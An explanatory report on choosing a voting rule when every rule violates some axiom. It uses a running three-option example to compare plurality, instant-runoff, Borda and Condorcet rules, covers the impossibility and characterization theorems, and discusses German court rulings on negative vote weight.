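# Choosing a voting rule when every rule violates some axiom

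## The rules, the axioms and the theorems that force a choice

A voting rule is a procedure that turns a set of ballots into a winner or a ranking of the options. With two options, the natural rule is to choose the one more voters prefer, and few people object to it. With three or more, "the option most people prefer" no longer has a single meaning, and rules that all look fair can elect different winners from the same ballots. The eighteenth-century French scholars Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about which winner to choose, and their dispute is still open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

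Social choice theory, the field that grew out of that dispute, compares rules largely by the axioms they satisfy. An axiom here is a property that a rule satisfies only if it holds for every possible set of ballots, so a single counterexample is a violation. Several theorems show that no rule for three or more options can satisfy all the axioms most people would ask for, so anyone who adopts such a rule accepts some violations, knowingly or not.

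### One profile, three winners

The rest of this report uses an example with 100 voters and three options, A, B and C. Forty voters rank the options ABC (A first, C last), 25 rank them BCA and 35 rank them CBA. The complete list of ballots in a decision is called its profile.

Plurality counts only first-place votes. A wins with 40, against 35 for C and 25 for B, even though 60 of the 100 voters rank A last.

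Instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, transfers each of its ballots to the next option listed, and repeats until one option has a majority. IRV eliminates B first. B's 25 ballots all list C next, so C beats A by 60 to 40.

The Borda count gives an option points for its place on every ballot. With m options, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and a last place 0. With three options that means 2, 1 and 0:

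- B: 2 × 25 + 1 × 40 + 1 × 35 = 125
- C: 2 × 35 + 1 × 25 = 95
- A: 2 × 40 = 80

B wins, and each of the three options has now won under a familiar rule.

Condorcet proposed comparing the options two at a time. B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, so B is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. A, which plurality elected, loses to each of the others by 40 to 60, so it is the Condorcet loser, the option that loses every head-to-head vote.

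The running example resembles a real election. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) reproduces a simplified approximation of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which used IRV. Of every 100 voters, 37 rank the Republican first, the Democrat second and the Progressive last; 29 rank them Democrat, Progressive, Republican; and 34 rank them Progressive, Democrat, Republican. The running example has the same three ballot types in nearly the same proportions. IRV eliminates the Democrat and elects the Progressive, although 66 of the 100 voters prefer the Democrat to the Progressive.

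Three other rules will come up often. All are Condorcet rules, meaning they always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Copeland's rule scores each option by its head-to-head wins minus its losses and elects the option with the highest score. In the running example, B scores 2, C scores 0 and A scores −2, so B wins. Maximin elects the option whose worst head-to-head margin is highest. B's worst margin is +20, A's is −20 and C's is −30, so B wins again. Kemeny's rule returns a whole ranking, the one that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise judgements as possible. The 100 voters make 300 such judgements, and the ranking BCA agrees with 185 of them, more than any other ranking does.

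Approval voting and score voting need a different ballot. In approval voting, each voter marks every option she finds acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. In score voting, each voter grades every option on a fixed scale, say 0 to 4, and the option with the highest average wins. The rankings in the running example do not determine the winner under either rule. Under approval voting, A wins with 40 if everyone approves only a first choice. B wins with all 100 if everyone approves a first and a second choice, and C wins with 60 if only the 25 BCA voters approve a second option. The voters report their views honestly in all three cases and differ only in where they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable options.

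### What people ask of a rule

*Anonymity* means that the outcome stays the same when two voters swap ballots. *Neutrality* means that if two options trade places on every ballot, they trade places in the outcome. No rule that satisfies both can always name a single winner. Suppose three voters cast the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet discovered, and it leaves the profile without a Condorcet winner. The three options differ only in name, so an anonymous and neutral rule has to declare a tie, which a lottery or a second vote must then break.

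A rule satisfies the *Pareto principle* if an option never wins when every voter ranks the same other option above it. It satisfies the *majority criterion* if an option that more than half the voters rank first always wins. Borda fails the majority criterion. With 60 ABC ballots and 40 BCA ballots, B gets 140 points and A gets 120. The *Condorcet winner criterion* is stronger than the majority criterion and requires the rule to elect any option that beats every rival head to head. The *Condorcet loser criterion* requires that an option that loses to every rival head to head never wins.

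Three further axioms concern what happens when ballots are changed or added. *Monotonicity* means that ranking the winner higher on some ballots never makes it lose. IRV violates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 17 voters: 6 ABC, 5 CAB, 4 BCA and 2 BAC. C is eliminated first, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the two BAC voters move A up to first place, B has only 4 first places and is eliminated instead of C, and C then beats A by 9 to 8. This can't happen in the running example. Raising C would eliminate A only if at least 16 of the ABC voters put C first, and that would give C a majority of 51.

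*Participation* means that no voter gets a better result by staying home than by voting sincerely. A violation is called the no-show paradox, and the running example contains one. When all 100 voters turn out under IRV, C wins, which is the worst result for the 40 ABC voters. If 16 of them stay home, A has 24 first places, B has 25 and C has 35. A is eliminated, its 24 ballots transfer to B, and B beats C by 49 to 35. The 16 absentees prefer B to C, so they get a better result by not voting. The axiom is about a single voter, and the example violates it in that form too. If the 16 return one at a time, the arrival of one of them moves A past B in the first count and changes the winner from B to C.

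*Reinforcement* means that if two separate electorates choose the same winner, the combined electorate chooses it too.

The next two axioms concern the list of options. Clones are options so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other, and *clone independence* means that adding or removing a clone never changes whether an option outside the set of clones wins. In the running example, B and C are clones, and plurality elects A only because both are running. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* goes much further and requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Plurality violates this too. If the 25 BCA voters switch to CBA, no one has changed their mind about A and C, but C now has 60 first places and finishes above A.

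*Strategyproofness*, finally, means that no voter ever gains by submitting a ballot that misstates her preferences.

The table compares the rules on the axioms where they differ. Most of it follows Nurmi (2010), a comparison in *Applied Social Choice* that treats every rule as a way of choosing winners. The clone column follows Holliday and Pacuit for plurality, IRV, Copeland and maximin.

| Rule | Majority | Condorcet winner | Condorcet loser | Monotonicity | Participation | Reinforcement | Clone independence |
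|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| IRV | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Borda | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Approval, score | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | depends |
| Copeland | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Maximin | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Kemeny | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Maximin can elect a Condorcet loser when the other options beat one another by wide margins in a cycle but each beats the loser only narrowly, because the loser's worst defeat is then the smallest. Approval and score voting fail the majority criterion even with two options. Under score voting, for example, B wins if 51 voters grade A at 1 and B at 0 while 49 grade B at 4 and A at 0. Whether clones matter under these two rules depends on whether voters give them the same mark. All the rules satisfy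 anonymity and neutrality as long as ties are left unbroken. All the ranked rules satisfy Pareto, but approval does not, because voters who all prefer A to B may still approve both.

Which rule looks best in such a table depends heavily on which criteria the table includes. On Nurmi's nine criteria, Kemeny's rule does at least as well as IRV everywhere and better on two, so nobody who cared only about those nine would pick IRV. But the nine don't include clone independence, which IRV satisfies and Kemeny's rule does not.

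### Four theorems

No ranked rule in the table satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem explains why. Arrow considered rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required that the rule accept every possible combination of rankings, that the group rank X above Y whenever all voters do, that independence of irrelevant alternatives hold, and that there be no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences the group ranking always copies. No rule meets all four conditions. In practice people give up independence, which many theorists think is too strong anyway. Holliday and Pacuit keep a narrower condition, which says that if X would win without Y in the race, and more voters prefer X to Y than the reverse, then adding Y must not make a third option win. IRV violates even this condition in the running example. B beats C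 by 65 to 35 without A, and 60 voters rank B above A, but C wins when A runs.

Score voting technically avoids Arrow's theorem because grades contain information that rankings do not, at least if voters keep their grades fixed when the list of options changes. It is still vulnerable to strategic voting.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in the 1970s. As Xia (2021) states it in *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion*, no rule that picks a single winner from three or more options is strategyproof if it respects unanimity and has no dictator. Under IRV in the running example, eight ABC voters can gain by ranking B first and A second. The first count is then A 32, B 33 and C 35, so A is eliminated and B beats C by 65 to 35, which all eight prefer to a win for C. Voters can also be tempted to misreport under rules that use grades,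 since they can exaggerate the grades they give.

The third theorem, which Hervé Moulin proved in 1988, is that with four or more options, every Condorcet rule that always produces a single winner violates participation on some profile. Moulin's proof needed 25 voters. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) expressed the question as a formula of propositional logic and used a computer to reduce the number to 12. It can't be reduced further, because the computer also constructed a Condorcet rule that satisfies participation for four options and up to 11 voters. With four options, some rules can violate participation with fewer voters, maximin with seven and Kemeny with four, however ties are broken. The theorem doesn't extend to three options, because maximin with a fixed order for breaking ties then satisfies participation for any number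 of voters.

This is less worrying if participation is too strong a requirement, as Holliday and Pacuit think. A new voter who ranks X above Y also ranks the other options, so her ballot may strengthen the rival that threatens X and weaken the rival that threatens Y. Holliday and Pacuit argue that in a cycle, switching the winner from X to Y can then be sensible. They insist only that extra voters who rank an option last should never make it win, and that extra voters who rank it first should never make it lose. Maximin meets both conditions. IRV violates the first in the running example, where the 16 returning voters all rank C last and their votes make C win.

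The fourth result, due to Peyton Young, is that no Condorcet rule has reinforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a short proof. One district has six voters, two each with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which form a perfect cycle. Another has three voters, one with ABC and two with BAC, so B is its Condorcet winner. If a Condorcet rule with reinforcement elects B, alone or in a tie, in the first district, then B alone must win when the two districts merge. But in the merged electorate A beats both B and C by five to four, so the rule must elect A. Relabelling the candidates in the second district produces the same contradiction for A and for C, so the rule cannot elect anyone in the first.

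Kemeny's rule is not a counterexample, because it satisfies reinforcement only as a rule for rankings. If two electorates share a winning ranking, the merged electorate keeps it. Nurmi points out that reinforcement fails when Kemeny's rule is used only to pick winners. Two districts may both rank B first but order the other candidates differently. They then share no winning ranking, so reinforcement for rankings does not guarantee that B wins in the merged electorate.

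Moulin's and Young's results show that any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one violates reinforcement, and with four or more options it also violates participation. Plurality and Borda satisfy both axioms but sometimes pass over the Condorcet winner. IRV also sometimes passes over the Condorcet winner, and it satisfies neither axiom. These results don't establish how often the profiles that cause these failures occur, which is a separate empirical question.

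### What to write down first

Whether a rule's violation of an axiom matters depends on the decision, so a comparison of rules should first describe the decision, starting with the question being decided and whether the group wants one winner or a full ranking. Kemeny's rule, for example, can satisfy an axiom when used for one of these purposes and fail it when used for the other.

The next consideration is what the options are and who may propose them. Someone who controls the list can add clones, but someone who controls the order of the votes can do more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters whose ballots are BDCA, ABDC and CABD. A moderator first puts A against B, then the winner against C, then the winner of that vote against D. A beats B, C beats A, and D beats C, so D is elected even though every voter ranks B above D.

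The choice also depends on how many voters there are, who admits them, and whether the organisers will count them together or by district. Nurmi remarks that reinforcement has no practical bearing on a committee, which always counts all its ballots at once, but a federation whose regions vote separately might reasonably insist on it. With four options, a voting rule can satisfy both the Condorcet criterion and participation for a committee of 11, but not for a committee of 12.

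The ballot format determines which rules can be used. Full rankings contain more information than a single mark, but ranking a long list of options takes voters a lot of effort. Approval marks and grades contain information that no ranking has.

The stakes also matter, meaning how much harm a bad result would do and who would suffer it. Xia calculates that for many rules, under a broad class of models, the chance of violating the Condorcet criterion or participation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of voters n grows. If every violation forces a revote that burdens each voter, the total burden of one violation grows with n, so the expected burden still rises, roughly as √n.

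The last thing to record is whether the decision recurs. A group that votes once can treat an odd result as bad luck, but if it votes every month under the same rule, members have time to learn where the rule fails, and the same people may lose each time.

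## Picking the rule that a set of axioms singles out

An organisation that has described its decision still needs to find a rule with the properties it wants. Some lists of axioms are too long for any rule to satisfy, as Arrow's theorem shows, but sometimes exactly one rule satisfies a shorter list. Economists call a proof of this a characterization theorem. It supports the rule because anyone who accepts all the axioms has to accept the rule, so anyone who objects to the rule must say which axiom is wrong.

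### Majority rule with two options

Kenneth May proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1952. It shows that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and *positive responsiveness*. Positive responsiveness means that if X was tied or winning, and some voters move towards X while none move away, then X wins alone.

The proof is short enough to show with A and B from the running example, where 60 voters prefer B and 40 prefer A. If 20 of B's supporters were indifferent instead, the count would be 40 to 40. Swapping A and B on every ballot would leave that count unchanged, so an anonymous rule must give the same outcome as before. A neutral rule must give the outcome with A and B swapped. Only a tie satisfies both requirements. When the 20 indifferent voters return to B, positive responsiveness makes B the sole winner. The same steps work for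 any numbers.

*Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) reaches the same result from strategyproofness, extended to groups of voters. Suppose an anonymous and neutral rule makes A win when 40 voters prefer A and 60 prefer B. Then B must win when 40 prefer B and 60 prefer A. But 20 of A's supporters could then claim to prefer B, which would restore the first count and make A win. A rule that lets the minority win therefore lets some voters gain by misreporting their preferences.

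With two options, plurality, Borda and runoff voting all give the same result as majority rule, so May's theorem supports them all equally.

### Which axioms lead to which rule

With three or more options, most of the known theorems rely on reinforcement. A *scoring rule* gives each place on a ballot a fixed number of points and elects the option with the highest total, as plurality and Borda do. Young proved in 1975 that the scoring rules are exactly the rules that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and *continuity*. Continuity means roughly that adding a few voters to a large enough group can't change the outcome except by breaking ties. The theorem doesn't specify how many points each place gets, or even require a first place to be worth more than a last place.

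To single out Borda, Young had used a different list a year earlier: neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation. *Faithfulness* means that with only one voter, the outcome follows her ballot. *Cancellation* means that if every head-to-head contest is tied, all the options tie. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) sets out the same four axioms for the version of the theorem that yields a full ranking. Anonymity follows from them, so nobody has to assume it. On the running example, the axioms lead to B in three steps:

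1. Three voters with the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB form a perfect cycle, so neutrality makes all three options tie. A fourth voter with the ballot BAC would elect B on her own. B is the only winner the two groups share, so by reinforcement the four voters together elect B.
2. Two of those four ballots, CAB and BAC, are exact opposites. On their own they produce a complete tie, and by reinforcement a completely tied group changes nothing when it joins or leaves. The remaining two ballots, ABC and BCA, must therefore elect B.
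3. The running example consists of five such pairs, 20 more BCA ballots, and 35 pairs of the opposite ballots ABC and CBA. The first two groups elect B and the third is completely tied, so B wins.

A supporter of the Condorcet criterion can accept the result here, since B is also the Condorcet winner, but has good reason to object to the method. Steps 1 and 2 both assume that a tied group has no influence once it merges with another. In Young's nine-voter example from the previous section, six voters whose preferences form a perfect cycle join three who elect B. Under that assumption, reinforcement requires B to win, although A is now the Condorcet winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) reports that, with three options, nine is the smallest number of voters at which reinforcement and the Condorcet criterion conflict.

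This supporter has less reason to object to cancellation alone, because Copeland, maximin and Kemeny all satisfy it. The problem is combining it with reinforcement, which lets us delete ballots that cancel out without changing the result. Supporters of plurality can object to cancellation itself. If one voter submits ABC and another CBA, cancellation requires a three-way tie, although nobody ranks B first. So the theorem doesn't settle whether to elect the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner when they differ. That still depends on whether tied groups of ballots should count for nothing.

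Kemeny's rule also has a theorem based on reinforcement, applied here to rankings. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that among anonymous rules that return rankings, only Kemeny's satisfies neutrality, reinforcement and a Condorcet condition on neighbours. Under that condition, if a majority prefers X to Y, no winning ranking may place Y directly above X. If X and Y tie head to head and are next to each other in a winning ranking, swapping them must give another winning ranking. In the running example, only BCA meets the condition, so reinforcement isn't needed to choose between rankings. It matters when majorities cycle and several rankings meet the condition. Supporters of Borda and of Kemeny can both appeal to reinforcement, but they disagree about whether it should apply when two districts agree on a winner or when they agree on a whole ranking.

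For approval ballots, Peter Fishburn showed that approval voting is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation. Cancellation means that all options tie when each has the same number of approvals. Nathan (2023) notes in *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* that a later proof doesn't need neutrality. Nathan also gives a version that replaces cancellation with *disjoint equality*, meaning that if there are two voters and they approve no options in common, all the options either of them approves tie.

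This version gives very short derivations. If only the 25 BCA voters in the running example approve a second option, the ballots are 40 for A, 25 for both B and C, and 35 for C. We can pair 35 of the A ballots with the 35 C ballots, and each pair gives a tie between A and C. We can then pair the other five A ballots with five BC ballots, and each pair gives a three-way tie. The remaining 20 BC ballots give a tie between B and C. C is the only option in all three ties, so it wins by reinforcement.

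Brandl and Peters, in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* (2022), give eight characterizations of approval voting. All eight use reinforcement, and the other axioms they consider include strategyproofness and clone independence. They assume that each voter divides the options into two classes, good and bad. A voter with a finer ranking has to decide where to draw the line, and the theorems don't cover that choice. The results also depend partly on the ballot format. *Approval voting without ballot restrictions* derives a family of rules from reinforcement and two other axioms, and the family includes both plurality and approval voting.

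The last of these theorems allows the rule to choose a lottery, which assigns a probability to each option. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) uses two axioms. The first is that if two electorates choose the same lottery, the merged electorate must choose it too. The second is that clones must not affect the probability of any other option, and must share their joint probability in the proportions they would get if only they were running. No reasonably decisive rule satisfies both axioms without lotteries, but exactly one does when lotteries are allowed, and it is called *maximal lotteries*. Let M(x, y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery with probabilities p(x) is maximal if the sum of p(x) × M(x, y) over all x is at least zero for every option y, so that no option beats the lottery on average.

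A Condorcet winner gets probability 1, so B wins the running example. The rule randomises when majorities cycle. Dasgupta and Maskin give an example with 35 voters for XYZ, 33 for YZX and 32 for ZXY. X beats Y by 34 votes, Y beats Z by 36, and Z beats X by 30. The maximal lottery gives X a probability of 36 per cent, Y 30 per cent and Z 34 per cent.

Lotteries also remove the clash in Young's nine-voter example. The six voters in the cycle choose a lottery that gives each option a one-third chance, and the other three choose B for certain. Because the two groups choose different outcomes, reinforcement doesn't apply and A can win the merged vote. Brandl and colleagues present this as one possible resolution of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet. They concede that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial, and think the rule suits groups that vote often on small matters,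 such as where to have lunch.

### How much the theorems prove

People usually accept reinforcement because they picture two towns that both clearly prefer B. IRV can violate reinforcement even in that case. If one town casts 6 ABC, 4 BAC and 3 CBA ballots and the other casts 6 CBA, 4 BCA and 3 ABC, B is both the Condorcet winner and the IRV winner in each town. In the merged count B has 8 first places against 9 each for A and C, so IRV eliminates B first. A Condorcet rule would still elect B, because an option that beats every rival in both towns also beats them in the merged vote. Such a rule can violate reinforcement only if at least one town has no Condorcet winner, as in the nine-voter example, and few people have any firm intuition about such a case. A defender of the axiom can reply that it would be useless if it were limited to easy cases, and that the proof at least shows people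 the hard case before they commit themselves. That's fair, but the argument against Condorcet rules is then only as strong as people's judgement about the hard case.

Some axioms also look purely technical. One of them, continuity, excludes plurality with ties broken by Borda points, a rule many committees would find sensible. When two options tie under plurality, the Borda leader wins no matter how many copies of the electorate vote, but a single extra voter who ranks the other option first reverses the result. The theorem on maximal lotteries needs several such technical conditions. Brandl and Brandt found that without the requirement that one extra voter can always resolve a tie, a rule that declares every lottery acceptable on every profile also satisfies the remaining axioms. The theorem also assumes an unlimited supply of possible options. With a fixed stock of four or more, other rules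 satisfy the axioms too, although the lotteries they choose are still approximately maximal. The usual defence of technical conditions, that they exclude only odd rules, is therefore partly right, but it has to be checked for each condition.

Rival rules also have theorems that single them out, so having one does not set a rule apart. Baldwin's rule, for example, repeatedly eliminates the option with the lowest Borda score and recounts. It is a Condorcet rule, because a Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score and so never comes last. *Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule* (2026) derives it from neutrality, faithfulness, a form of cancellation, and two axioms about eliminations. One of these requires the remaining options to be ranked as if the eliminated ones had never run. The theorems are still useful for comparing two rules, since they reduce the choice between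 Borda and Baldwin to a few statements that people can discuss without knowing either procedure.

Ariel Procaccia (2019) objects in *Axioms Should Explain Solutions* that theorists write axioms to persuade whoever adopts a rule, when in practice axioms should mainly explain outcomes to the people affected. His model is Spliddit, a website that divides rent among flatmates so that nobody would rather have another person's room at that room's price. It might show a user that she values her room at $535 and pays $290, a gain of $245, while the basement would have meant a loss of $490. She can check this against her own figures.

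Voting axioms rarely help explain a single outcome. Monotonicity and reinforcement compare several profiles, so a voter who wants to know why a candidate won has to think about ballots that nobody cast. The Condorcet criterion does explain a single outcome ("B beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35"), but only if there is a Condorcet winner. Procaccia had this problem with his voting website, RoboVote, when some users who had chosen papers for conference awards wrote to ask for a better explanation. If the winner was a Condorcet winner, he could tell them so. Otherwise he could only point out that several simple rules agreed with the result.

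One answer is to chain axioms together until they force the actual outcome, as the three steps for Borda did above. Olivier Cailloux and Ulle Endriss have an algorithm for this that works on any Borda result, but Procaccia doubts that people could follow its explanations in their current form. People may not need a complete proof. In an experiment in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (2022), automatically generated explanations satisfied participants about as well as crowdsourced ones, and left fewer of them believing that a different option should have won. This is evidence that explanations help people accept a result, but it doesn't show that the rule behind the result was a good choice.

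### Comparing rules by the preferences they can handle

Dasgupta and Maskin start from Arrow's result that no rule satisfies all their axioms on every profile, and ask which rule satisfies them under the widest range of circumstances. They call the set of preferences that voters might hold a *domain*. Their six axioms are Pareto, anonymity, neutrality, decisiveness (ties almost never happen), ordinality (only rankings matter) and a version of independence under which the winner must still win if a losing option drops out. They assume a very large electorate in which nobody is indifferent between any two options. "Majority rule" here means electing the Condorcet winner.

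They proved the main result in 2008. Majority rule satisfies all six axioms on a domain exactly when the domain contains no Condorcet cycle, meaning no three options X, Y and Z for which the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY are all possible. Majority rule satisfies the axioms on every domain where any other rule does. If the other rule ever picks a different winner on such a domain, majority rule also satisfies the axioms on another domain where that rule fails them.

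The rankings in the running example, ABC, BCA and CBA, form a domain without a cycle. Plurality and IRV fail on it, because plurality elects A, which would lose to B if C dropped out, and IRV elects C, which would lose to B if A dropped out. Borda fails in the earlier case of 60 ABC and 40 BCA ballots, where it elects B although A would win if C dropped out.

A supporter of score voting could reject ordinality. The 2020 paper answers this by adding strategyproofness and showing that, together with decisiveness, it implies ordinality for practically all profiles. A voter who honestly grades two candidates 8 and 7 does better to report 10 and 1. With strategyproofness added, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies the axioms on any domain where they are compatible. A supporter of Borda can still reject the independence axiom, so this argument also depends on which axioms are chosen.

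The result depends even more on the domain. Voters who rank candidates by distance on a left–right scale never produce a cycle. Dasgupta and Maskin also cite a study of more than 1,500 Australian races that found a Condorcet winner in every one. But an election can have a Condorcet winner even when some voters hold each of the three rankings that could form a cycle, and the theorem doesn't cover such an electorate. The Australian evidence therefore supports majority rule as a practical method more than it supports the theorem's premise.

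When majorities cycle, majority rule elects nobody. Dasgupta and Maskin then draw a winner at random from the Smith set, the smallest group of options whose members each beat everyone outside it. In their 35–33–32 example the Smith set contains all three options, so each gets a one-third chance. Copeland's rule produces a three-way tie, maximin and Kemeny elect X, and the maximal lottery gives X a slightly higher chance than the other two. All these methods are Condorcet rules, so the domain theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another.

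## Ranking the failures by how bad they are

Few people would consider every axiom violation equally serious. The political scientist Dan Felsenthal checked 18 voting rules against 15 paradoxes, which he defines as outcomes that seem both surprising and undesirable. Plurality and Borda have the fewest, with six each, while Copeland and Kemeny have seven and IRV has ten. Felsenthal warns that this count may be misleading because some paradoxes are special cases of others and some are far worse than others.

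He thinks a few failures should disqualify a rule however rarely they occur. He would reject a rule that can elect a Condorcet loser, or an option when every voter prefers the same alternative to it. He would also reject a rule if ranking the winner higher can make it lose, or if an option that a majority ranks first can lose. He weighs the remaining paradoxes, such as violations of participation and reinforcement, by how often they occur.

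Most familiar rules fail this test. Plurality and maximin can elect a Condorcet loser, IRV violates monotonicity, Borda can fail to elect a majority's first choice, and approval and score voting have several of the disqualifying faults. Only three of the 18 rules pass: Copeland, Kemeny and Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Felsenthal then drops Black's rule because it can elect an option from a group whose members all lose to every option outside the group. He prefers Kemeny to Copeland for elections with few candidates, mainly because Copeland produces more ties.

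### Can a failure be outweighed?

Felsenthal concedes that judging severity is largely subjective, but he believes there is wide agreement on his list. At a workshop he attended in 2010, 22 of the specialists marked the rules they would approve for electing their town's mayor. Approval voting came first with 15 votes, IRV came second with 10, and Kemeny got 8. However, Felsenthal's list rules out both approval voting and IRV.

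Someone who approves of an excluded rule presumably thinks that every failure should be weighed by how much harm it does and how often, and that a rule's other merits can outweigh it. One argument for this view is that violations of the same axiom can differ greatly in severity. In the three-voter example with a moderator, a sequence of votes elected D although everyone ranked B above D. Approval voting also violates Pareto, but only mildly. If every voter prefers A to B and nobody approves B without approving A, then B can at most tie with A, and only if everyone who approves A also approves B.

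A blanket exclusion can also reject a rule for a failure that can't happen in the decision at hand. Maximin can elect a Condorcet loser only when there are at least four options. With three, the other two options both beat the loser, and at least one of them doesn't lose to the other. That option has no defeats, so maximin ranks it above the loser. A group that only votes on three options therefore has no reason to reject maximin for this failure.

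The case for a fixed limit is that some outcomes are hard to defend to the people they hurt. If a candidate lost because too many people supported her, it is a weak defence to tell her that this seldom happens. Germany's highest court has ruled on a failure of roughly this kind.

### Negative vote weight in Germany

Voters in German federal elections cast a first vote for a constituency candidate and a second vote for a party's list in their state. Under the law in force in 2005, the second votes determined how many seats each party was due nationally, and each party then divided its seats among its state lists. But a party kept every constituency it won, even if that was more seats than its list was due in that state. The extra seats are called overhang seats.

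Suppose a party's second votes entitle it to ten seats, four in state X and six in state Y, and it wins five constituencies in X and few in Y. It keeps all five seats in X, so it has eleven in total. If it then gains second votes in X, the division may shift to five and five. It already had five seats in X, so it gains none there and loses one in Y, leaving it with ten seats despite winning more votes.

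In Germany's 2005 election, one Dresden constituency voted two weeks after the rest of the country, so its voters could work out in advance that too many second votes would lose the Christian Democrats (CDU) a seat in parliament. CDU supporters therefore had a reason to give their second votes to another party, and many apparently did. The CDU won the constituency and received 38,208 second votes there, compared with about 50,000 in 2002. With 3,387 more, it would have had one seat fewer.

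The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in July 2008 that this effect, known as negative vote weight, violated the constitution. According to its press release on the judgment, *Provisions of the Federal Electoral Act* (2008), an electoral system may leave some votes without influence, as majority voting does, but it may not let a vote damage the goal for which the voter cast it. The judges added that voters could not tell whether they were helping or hurting their party, and they did not think that the interests of the federal states justified the effect.

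So far this resembles Felsenthal's position, but the judges also considered how often the effect occurred and what would be lost by removing it. They noted that it was not rare, since it usually influenced the result whenever overhang seats arose, and that parliament could remove it without giving up proportional representation. They left the sitting parliament in office and allowed three years for a new law, although about 19,500 fewer second votes in Hamburg could have given the Social Democrats another seat.

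Parliament's replacement gave each state a number of seats that depended on turnout, so a party's extra voters could bring their state another seat that a rival might win. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this law down too, and rejected the defence that nobody could predict the effect or exploit it. But it allowed an exception for "rare, unavoidable exceptional cases", according to its press release, *New procedure for allocating delegates’ seats in the German Bundestag unconstitutional* (2012). The decision left Germany without a valid way to allocate seats, and Haug (2012) criticised the judges for taking over the legislature's job in *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht als Gesetzgeber anstelle des Gesetzgebers*.

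The Federal Constitutional Court upheld a later law by five votes to three. According to the court's *The 2020 Federal Elections Act is constitutional* (2023), the majority reasoned that a party that gained votes under this law might fail to gain a seat but would not lose any. Across its rulings, the court treats a vote that backfires as a serious wrong but tolerates it where it is rare and no reasonable design would prevent it. The rulings concern the division of seats among parties, so they don't settle anything about single-winner rules, but the reasoning is easy to apply there.

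### Telling grave failures from mild ones

Following the judges, we can ask whether a failure makes someone worse off for taking part honestly. IRV did this in the running example, where 16 of the ABC voters would have done better to stay at home. Felsenthal's list looks odd by this standard, because it excludes rules that violate monotonicity but not rules that violate participation. Had he excluded those too, he would have had to exclude every Condorcet rule, including Kemeny, because Moulin's theorem shows that they all violate participation when there are four or more options.

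He has a partial defence, because a failure is easier to tolerate if it happens only when majorities cycle. Extra voters who prefer X to Y can't turn a majority for X over Y into a majority for Y over X. So if their votes change a Condorcet rule's winner from X to Y, at least one of the two counts, with or without them, must have no Condorcet winner. IRV's failure in the running example can't be defended this way, because B is the Condorcet winner whether or not the 16 vote. The German exception for unavoidable cases would probably divide the rules in the same way, provided that cycles are rare, which is discussed in the next section.

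Besides honest participation, it matters whether a majority has a complaint, meaning that it prefers some other option to the winner. Plurality never gives voters a worse result for turning out, but in the running example it elects A, whom 60 of the 100 voters rank last. In a majority cycle, though, some majority has a complaint whoever wins. With the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, for example, two of the three voters always prefer the same other candidate to the winner. The complaint is strong only if a different winner would have left no majority with a complaint, that is, if the rule failed to elect a Condorcet winner.

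A failure is no worse for being visible in the published count, though visibility does affect how the public reacts. In the running example, plurality's totals of 40, 35 and 25 don't show that A would lose to both rivals, and the ballots contain no rankings from which anyone could find out. IRV's totals show C beating A by 60 to 40 in the last round, but not that B would have beaten C by 65 to 35. The voters who prefer B have the same complaint whether or not they know about it, and a hidden failure is harder to correct, which is a good reason to publish complete ballots.

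It is more useful to ask whether a small change to the rule would have avoided the failure. The number of ballots that would have to change is a poor guide to how bad a failure is. In the running example, if six BCA voters switched to CBA, C would beat A under plurality by 41 to 40. If six CBA voters switched to BCA instead, IRV would eliminate C first and elect B. The two original results are equally close, but plurality's winner, A, is the last choice of 60 voters, while IRV's winner, C, is the last choice of 40.

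Changing IRV to check for a Condorcet winner before eliminating anyone would have elected B from the same ballots. Other repairs have bigger drawbacks. Adding a runoff between the top two candidates stops plurality from electing a Condorcet loser, but makes it violate monotonicity and participation. Young proved that no repair can give a Condorcet rule reinforcement. That failure also looks fairly mild by the other tests, since it doesn't mean that anyone's honest ballot backfired or that the rule passed over a majority's choice.

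### Five voters who divide Borda and Condorcet

Borda's violation of the majority criterion is the hardest to rank. With three ABC ballots and two BCA ballots, the same proportions as the earlier 60 and 40, Borda elects B by seven points to six, although a majority of voters rank A first.

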